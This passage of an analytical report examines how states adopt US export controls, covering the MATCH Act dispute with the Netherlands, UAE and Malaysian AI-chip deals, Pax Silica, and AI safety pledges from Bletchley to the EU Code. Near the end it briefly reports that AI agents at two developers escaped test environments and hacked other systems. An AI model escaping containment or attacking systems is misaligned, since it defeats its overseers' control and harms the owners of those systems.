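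| Provision | As introduced, April | Baumgartner's substitute, April | Package reported in early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Not reported |
| Licences for listed equipment | Refuse | Presume refusal | Not reported |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required | American permission required |

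Baumgartner kept the 240-day period when he proposed adding the measure to the House defence bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would also have required officials to consult allies about which equipment and factories to list.

The 2023 controls give some idea of which deadlines are realistic. Japan's took effect about four months after it announced its plans, and the Netherlands' about six months after. Japan would have met a 150-day deadline that began with its announcement, and the Netherlands would have narrowly missed one. Counting from the American controls of October 2022, however, Japan took about nine months and the Netherlands almost eleven. A government that has already decided to match the American controls could act in time, but one that still has to be persuaded would probably need longer. But a longer deadline would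 also give Chinese factories more time to stock up.

### The bill reaches the defence package

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, which makes it a useful place to put measures that might not pass alone. In July, senators moved to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to it, and Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three.

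The Dutch government lobbied against the bill throughout the year. By late June its ministers had gone to Washington twice in a short period to discuss it (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026). He said the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China.

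On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to put all three bills in the defence package. The MATCH Act then appeared close to passing.

On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who supports limiting China's access to advanced chip technology, considered the bill too broad as written. Gallego said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week for more talks.

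### Compulsion and consent

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that voluntary alignment has left a gap. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) says the bill would keep adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment they could not build themselves, whether from the United States or its partners. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says it would close the gap between American and allied controls. Without matching rules, American companies give up orders that their foreign competitors can fill, and China still gets the equipment.

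A fixed deadline would also make delay less attractive. An ally that expects Washington to wait can let its companies keep selling while it negotiates, as happened for several months in 2023. Under the MATCH Act, an ally that missed the deadline would lose control over its companies' licences. ASML would find American law hard to ignore, because its machines contain chips that the FDPR covers and light sources made by its subsidiary in California.

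The Dutch government objects mainly to the method. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands would always make its own decisions on export controls, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also said allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation.

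Losing an ally's consent could make export controls harder to enforce. American officials can claim jurisdiction over a Dutch machine, but without Dutch help they would find it much harder to check what ASML's engineers do in a Chinese factory. If CSIS is right that enforcement capacity and willingness both matter, forcing an ally to adopt a rule could make the ally less willing to enforce it. Critics of the missile sanctions bill also feared that allies would cooperate less.

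American pressure worked on Sweden and Switzerland in 1951 and on Israel in 1991, but it failed with European governments in the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline. The Dutch case today looks more like the pipeline dispute, because the American demand is public and the European Commission has criticised it too. The Netherlands, however, has less room to defy Washington than those governments had, since ASML depends heavily on American technology.

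ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has made a different argument, that restrictions would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, and China already has strong reasons to replace foreign equipment. Restrictions could still speed up that work, particularly if Chinese factories could no longer rely on foreign companies to maintain their machines. The bill partly allows for this by requiring officials to review the equipment list every year, so some tools might come off it once China could make comparable ones.

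Washington had not recently made a serious attempt at persuasion, which weakens the case for compulsion. It did not substantively update its own chipmaking controls between December 2024 and the introduction of the MATCH Act, and Faisal reports that in December 2026 it was still allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China case by case. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should stop servicing older machines while an American company may still apply to sell AI chips. The bill requires officials to assess incentives but does not create new ones, so the administration would have to offer any others, such as a place in the Pax Silica partnership.

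The administration would also decide whether allied controls had "the same practical effect" as American ones, so the effect of even a compulsory deadline would depend on its willingness to confront allies. If it remained reluctant, it could accept weaker controls as equivalent.

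## 2023–2026: states that buy chips or host data centres

The Netherlands and Japan can resist American demands to some extent because they make machines that chip factories everywhere need. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Malaysia are in a weaker position because they want to host large data centres, and the chips for these come mostly from American companies. The US government worries that the chips will end up in China, or that Chinese companies will rent access to them over the internet. It has therefore asked buyers to control re-exports and check their customers, much as it asked Sweden and Switzerland in 1951 to stop re-exports to the Soviet bloc.

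### G42 gives up its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. It used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and invested in Chinese technology firms, so American officials feared it might pass American technology to China. In October 2023 BIS, the American licensing agency, extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to more countries, including the UAE.

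That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In January 2024, the chair of the House committee on China still asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting trade with G42. A month later, G42's investment arm said it had sold its Chinese holdings.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies backed the deal with binding security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. According to the New York Times, these protected the AI products Microsoft shared with G42 and required G42 to remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft needed American licences to bring chips into the UAE, so it had its own reason to make sure G42 complied.

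The timing suggests that the motive was market access. G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers within two months of the new licence requirement, before it received anything in return. Replacing hardware and selling shares cost money, which makes the break more convincing than a statement of intent. But the promise came from a company, and the UAE government did not have to accept a general rule about Chinese technology.

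### The AI Diffusion Rule offers published terms

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to replace such individual bargains with a worldwide system. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) tightened the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of the most capable closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

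The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits.
- Most other countries, including the UAE, Malaysia, Singapore, India and Israel, received quotas.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy almost nothing.

BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A country in the middle tier could import up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

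A government could double its quota by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy. A company could get a separate and much larger allowance if it met conditions on the physical security of its data centres, cybersecurity, staff and reporting. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving access to "entities and destinations" willing to accept such safeguards.

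These were the closest thing to published terms of adherence for AI chips. A government could read in advance what it would gain by matching American controls, as it could under section 5(k) during the Cold War. The quotas also gave it a reason to match the controls, since 50,000 chips would not be enough for a country that wanted to host several large data centres.

No government had time to test the offer. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). Chip companies and partner governments had protested against the quotas. The administration promised a replacement but did not issue one, and the rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen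 months.

### The UAE's agreements of 2025 and its reward in 2026

Two days after the withdrawal, the US and the UAE announced a framework for cooperation on AI during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. It included a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. One year's imports at that level would have been about ten times the basic three-year quota under the abandoned rule.

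In return the UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones, protect the chips against diversion and match its investment at home with investment in American data centres. The chips came more slowly than the announcement suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) reports that advanced American chips arrived in May 2026, a year after the framework.

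Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, also describes a G42 system called the Common Operating Picture, which gives American partners "continuous, verifiable visibility" over the American chips in the country. If it works as described, it goes further than anything the missile or nuclear suppliers ask of an adherent. But Almheiri's job is to promote trade with the United States, which is a good reason to present the system favourably.

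BIS granted the UAE a larger reward in July 2026. It moved the country into Country Group A:5, its category for the most trusted destinations, and removed it from two groups that carry extra restrictions on missile technology and on chemical and biological goods. The UAE received this status without joining any of the four supplier regimes, whose members BIS lists in separate columns of its country group table.

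Despite the UAE's new status, BIS still requires a licence for AI chips going there unless every final user is on an approved list. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the list contains the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Part of this requirement was based on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing against most of the world but had not yet repealed.

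G42 and Core42 keep their places only until 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies by then. If they don't, they can reapply, and BIS will decide case by case. Israel could keep its own arms industry when it accepted the missile rules, but the United States is asking the UAE's leading AI company to become American, which would bring it more fully under American law.

Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists BIS's reasons for the upgrade: the UAE's own export controls, more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and military cooperation, including the UAE's help in the American campaign against Iran that year. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments.

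This looks like a bilateral deal. A country with the same export controls but no air bases or sovereign wealth funds probably wouldn't get the same treatment. The UAE's conduct matters too, since BIS has an export control officer there and says it works closely with the local authorities. However, smugglers had used the UAE's ports heavily for years, and there is no public evidence yet on how many chips have been diverted since the agreements.

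### Malaysia's permit of July 2025

Malaysia's data centres belong to many companies, foreign and local, so Washington had no single company like G42 to bargain with. The data centres have drawn nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

On 14 July 2025, two months after Washington abandoned the quotas, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. It used the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, so it needed no new law. The Trump administration was then reportedly drafting a rule to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. In Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025), the former BIS adviser Collmann Griffin suggested that the permit might persuade Washington to leave Malaysia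 out of the rule.

The timing fits that motive. Malaysia took six years to pass its export control law after the Khan network's factory came to light, but it introduced the chip permit quickly when its data centres were at risk. The permit also put little burden on Malaysia, because it applies when chips leave the country or pass through it and does not interfere with data centres that keep their chips and rent them out.

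### The trade agreement of October 2025

Malaysia made a much broader promise on 26 October 2025, when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and Trump signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur. The agreement's text, as reproduced by the World Trade Institute in Bern, commits the United States to a revised tariff rate on Malaysian goods. Two articles in its economic security section deal with American restrictions on third countries.

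Article 5.1 of the agreement requires Malaysia to "adopt or maintain a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" when the United States restricts trade with a third country for national security reasons. Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force" and to cooperate in keeping its nationals from dealing with organisations on American blacklists. Hector (2025), a Malaysian activist who opposes the agreement, quotes both articles.

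Read literally, Article 5.2 is wider than adherence to any supplier regime. A state that adheres to the MTCR accepts future changes to one list, and 35 governments must agree on each change. Malaysia would instead accept a single government's controls on every kind of sensitive good. The words "in force" could mean the controls that existed when the agreement was signed or those Washington has in force at any later time.

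The two governments described the duty differently. *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a fact sheet from the US Trade Representative, refers only to "cooperating on export controls". Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, said publicly that Article 5.1 does not oblige the country to follow American sanctions. Under its reading, Malaysia would first discuss each case with Washington, then act under its own law after weighing the costs and benefits.

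Zafrul Aziz, the trade minister who negotiated the agreement, argued that the article covers only concerns both countries share (The Nation Thailand, *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*). His predecessor Azmin Ali, by then in opposition, called the article the "most damaging clause". Yin (2025), in *Malaysia’s Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, also concluded that Malaysia would have to mirror American restrictions, but only on "shared threats".

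If the duty depends on a shared concern, Malaysia can refuse by denying that it shares it. The United States could then raise the tariff again, so the clause's practical effect would depend on how much Malaysia feared a higher tariff. But in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them, which undermined both the reward of a lower tariff and the threat of a higher one.

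It is unclear whether the trade agreement was still binding by December 2026. Anwar told parliament that month that an American condition on chip exports was "subject to the existing agreements", but he did not name one. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of why Malaysia complied with American chip rules in 2026, though it still indicates what Malaysia was willing to sign in 2025.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

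A permit for moving chips does not cover customers who use them from abroad. A Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and train a model on them without importing anything. In mid-November 2026 BIS issued a rule, effective 19 November, to control remote access more like shipments (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main controls. The first applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

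The second control requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in the five countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

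Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 1,000 H100s and rent all of them to a Chinese developer. The company needs a licence because it is a Malaysian buyer, and the exporter also needs one under the worldwide control because the developer would receive about 15.8 million TPP. If the company rented out only 700, the developer would receive about 11 million TPP and the worldwide control would not apply, though the company would still need its licence. Splitting the 1,000 chips between two sites would not avoid the worldwide control if the company ran the sites as one linked system, because BIS adds their TPP together.

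If an American cloud company bought the same chips for its own Malaysian data centre, it would not need the second licence, but it would still face the limit on Chinese customers. The rule therefore favours American companies over Malaysian ones even in Malaysia. The UAE rule has a similar effect, since eight of the approved companies are American and the two local ones have a deadline to become American.

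The worldwide control also applies after chips are sold. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs permission, regardless of who bought the chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions", which matters to any operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips.

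### Malaysia complies and asks for names

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators on 18 November to comply. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington how the licences would work and what services data centres could still sell to third parties. Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports at the same time.

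On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rules because it lacked proper records of who had bought the chips. He had asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The 2025 permit regulated chips leaving Malaysia, but the country had no full record of chips coming in, so it would have had difficulty noticing when some went missing.

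The request also makes Malaysia's conduct harder to interpret. A government that wanted to look cooperative while doing little could cite a lack of data for a long time, but an honest government that lacked the data would need the same list. American exporters and BIS hold many of the records, so Washington could easily test Malaysia's intentions by handing over the names and seeing what Malaysian officials did.

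On the same day, Anwar accepted an American condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He would not extend it to companies from China or elsewhere that invest in Malaysia to make chips for their own markets. The condition appears to come from separate negotiations, since the November rule covers who may buy and use advanced chips, not where Malaysian factories may sell.

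Anwar defended the concession by saying Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry. He mentioned Nvidia and a $15 billion Google project. Malaysia thus follows American rules for American companies and technology but does not want those rules to govern its other trade.

### What reversals do to a promised reward

The American terms for these two buyers changed several times in three years.

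| Date | American step | Effect on the UAE | Effect on Malaysia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Licence requirement extended | Licence needed | No general licence requirement |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Quota planned | Quota planned |
| May 2025 | Rule no longer enforced | Licence still needed, but large purchases promised | No general licence requirement |
| July 2026 | UAE upgrade | No licence for approved users | None |
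| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Limit on serving Chinese customers | The same limit, and licences for non-American buyers |

A government deciding whether to adopt controls has to consider how long the reward will last as well as its size. If it sees a 10 per cent chance each year that the supplier will withdraw the reward, it can expect to keep the reward for ten years. At 50 per cent it can expect only two years, a short time to recover the cost of a large data centre, so the same reward justifies far less effort.

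Malaysia's experience would make another buyer cautious. Malaysia introduced its permit in July 2025, and sixteen months later Washington imposed the kind of restriction the permit was probably meant to prevent. BIS may have had good reasons, since the permit did not cover remote access and Malaysia lacked records. But there was no published standard for what Malaysia had to do to avoid the licence requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule had contained such standards, though with a quota attached.

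Reversals can also benefit states that wait. A government that rushed to negotiate a larger quota in early 2025 would have spent effort on an offer that Washington withdrew in May, while one that waited would have lost nothing. The UAE did even better under the terms that followed. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased US review of some chip sales to China, which gives Malaysia the same grounds for complaint as the Netherlands.

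India's nuclear exemption is more durable because the NSG could withdraw it only by consensus, whereas BIS can change a country's status by itself. BIS issued the November rule without the usual notice and comment. The UAE's reward has an expiry date for its two local companies. This keeps them careful, but it gives them a reason to avoid depending entirely on American supply.

Yet Malaysia told its data centres to comply even after its hopes had been disappointed. The United States could still withhold future chips and influence future investment, and a buyer can fear losing these even if it doesn't trust the supplier's promises. Unreliable policy therefore seems to weaken offers more than threats. However, the Malaysian case is only weeks old, and threats may also weaken if buyers expect a new administration or rule to remove them.

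### Pax Silica promises cooperation but sets no export controls

Pax Silica, the American-led partnership that the UAE joined, covers AI supply chains from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, but its founding declaration of December 2025 does not mention export controls. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints the declaration in full.

The signatories declare a shared vision, encourage joint projects and commit to cooperating on investment security. They also want to build networks and data centres free from control by "countries or entities of concern". In the passage closest to export controls, they stress the importance of "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies". The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own rules. The document contains no control list, no standard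 for judging an export and no procedure for consulting a member that has refused a sale.

The declaration is also vague about what signatories get in return. They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology, but the text does not define a trusted partner or specify how much access one would get. NE Global expected later work to include coordinated export control policies, and some members may pursue these among themselves. But a state that signs the declaration commits to far less than one that adheres to the MTCR.

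Accounts differ on which countries signed first. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global also includes the Netherlands and the UAE. Both countries attended the first summit on 12 December, but Almheiri says the UAE joined in January 2026, which supports the shorter list.

Ten more signatories joined the partnership at its second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Pax Silica Declaration*. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the EU signed that day. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* put the total at 24 members, including India, the Netherlands and Qatar. ITIF counted 25 by August.

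At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Signing that statement does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, although some states, such as the UAE, have signed both. Neither text commits a government to license chip exports.

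Membership in Pax Silica has not protected states from American controls either. Singapore was one of the first seven signatories, and eleven months later BIS put it among the five countries with a higher risk of diversion. The UAE joined later and received better terms, but these came from its own agreements with Washington. Membership may help a government attract projects and meet relevant officials, but it gives little reason to adopt stricter export controls unless the United States starts making access to chips depend on it.

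### China's draft controls and the prospect of two suppliers' rules

Buyers may also have to consider Chinese rules. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface.

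The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft already has some practical effect because, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

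The two systems control different things, but both can apply to the same data centre. If a Chinese company wanted to run a restricted model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it might need Beijing's permission. The chip supplier would also need Washington's permission if the company rented enough chips. The project could then go ahead only if both governments agreed, and the Malaysian government would control neither decision.

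A second supplier can strengthen a buyer's position if it offers an alternative. Malaysia could tell Washington that it might turn to Chinese technology, just as Pakistan did for reactors when other nuclear suppliers refused to sell. The draft limits that option somewhat by giving Beijing power over exports of the most sensitive technology, including some used in computing clusters. Open-source Chinese models would remain easy to obtain, but a buyer would still need chips to run them.

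Companies would find it much harder to follow both American and Chinese rules if China used its recent economic security laws to punish them for obeying the American ones. A data centre that dropped its Chinese customers to keep its supply of Nvidia chips could then lose business or supplies in China. Anwar told parliament, when asked about China imposing its own conditions, that this was a matter for private companies rather than the government. That position may be hard to maintain, because Malaysia has already told its data centres to comply with the American rules.

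## 2023–2026: who has accepted AI safety commitments and who has not

The American chip rules that Malaysia and the UAE have accepted cover where chips go and who uses them, but do not require anyone to test the models trained on those chips. Since 2023, governments and companies have made separate promises about testing, at summits and in voluntary codes. Most come with no reward for signing and no penalty for refusing, so signatures are easy to get and are weak evidence of later conduct.

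### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE took part, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments agreed to identify shared risks and build "respective risk-based policies", and accepted that national approaches might differ. The text has no control list, threshold or deadline, so a government could sign it without changing any rules.

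At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts shifted the emphasis to inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

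Both governments endorsed the next text, the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, and so did China. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91. The declaration is nonbinding. Its seven pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and "secure and trusted" systems, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). It had three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley declaration, but safety, the main subject at Bletchley, was only one of the seven pillars. The American endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the US government had changed its mind about safety rules since Paris.

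### What companies promised at Seoul

Companies accepted more specific duties at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each of the 16 original signatories promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable
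- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so
- publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in France.

Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may change its approach if it publicly explains why. The promises also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to assess.

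Four developers had earlier agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Seoul promise is easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

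Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI also signed just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR names the other eight in an undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Home of signatory | Published a framework | Had not published one |
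| --- | --- | --- |
| United States and Canada | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| France | None | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| UAE | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | None | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |

IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

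Ten of the twelve North American signatories kept this promise, but only two of the eight from elsewhere did. Those that did not include France's Mistral as well as China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai), so the gap is not simply between China and the West. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, confirmed in July 2026 that neither company had published a framework. It gave Mistral the lowest overall score.

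Legal requirements may explain some of the North American record. The institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A company that has to document its precautions for a regulator gives up little by publishing some of them.

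### What moved G42, TII and Zhipu

G42, the Abu Dhabi company that had promised to drop its Chinese suppliers, signed the Seoul commitments about a month after Microsoft announced its investment in the company. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body funded by the Abu Dhabi government, signed the same day. G42 published a framework, but TII had not done so when METR compiled its list.

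If G42 and TII had signed only for prestige or because their government wanted them to, they would have had similar reasons to follow through. G42 had more to gain from American confidence because its growth depended on chips that the US government had to license. Market access could explain the difference between them, but neither has given a reason for its decision, and TII may not consider its models frontier models.

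The companies also gained prestige early. When they signed, the UK government named Zhipu and TII at the top of its announcement, months before either had to publish anything. China's missile pledges had a similar weakness, because Washington often rewarded Beijing when it made them.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit itself. In January 2025, a month before the frameworks were due, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Zhipu then had much less to gain from American goodwill. But MiniMax and 01.AI published no frameworks either, so the blacklisting is at best part of the explanation.

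Zhipu has continued to make public gestures of support for AI safety. It answered the Future of Life Institute's surveys in 2025 and 2026, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. No one in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed. In the 2025 survey, Zhipu said it had a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025)). This is what one would expect from a company that wants recognition abroad but sees disclosure as a disadvantage.

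### China's domestic commitments

Chinese companies have also made AI Safety Commitments at home, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found closely resemble those made at Seoul. The companies promise to attack their own models to find severe threats, be open about what the models can do, and set up internal security structures. A Chinese developer can make these commitments without joining a list kept by the British government, much as Singapore adopted the Australia Group's control lists without sending the group a letter.

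The domestic promises have gaps too. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, was absent from a second round of them. It also reports that in July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. The three Chinese signatories at Seoul had promised to publish such a framework, but Shanghai AI Lab had not signed there.

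Chinese law imposes some duties on AI companies whether or not they have made a pledge. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report to the authorities. But these rules are mainly about controlling information. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Chinese companies for leaving the more extreme risks to government guidance.

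The China AI Safety and Development Association represents Chinese institutions in international discussions. According to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis, the government's support for it "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation", while the leadership's immediate priority is economic growth through AI. This suggests that Beijing is motivated more by international standing than by fear of the technology. However, this is an outside assessment from June 2025, before AI systems had shown the hacking abilities that alarmed governments in 2026.

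### The European Code has a law behind it

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. One that refuses must still obey the Act if it offers its models in the EU, and has to demonstrate compliance another way.

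The Code is also much more specific than the Seoul text. For instance, a signatory has between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The table shows how the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index responded to this Code and to two other sets of promises. The last column refers to a White House accord of September 2026, described below.

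| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU Code | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Signed (by Google) |
| Meta | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed | No public stance | Not a signatory |
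| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No public stance | Not a signatory |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No public stance | Not a signatory |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but considered other parts, especially those on copyright, harmful to innovation. Neither company objected mainly to safety tests. Meta has published a safety framework and signed the American accord, so its refusal looks more like resistance to European regulation.

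The Act's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

The first cases may involve companies that signed the Code. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating such testing. If they are right, the strongest powers any government has over these models will not cover some of the most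 serious incidents so far.

### Promises that weakened after signature

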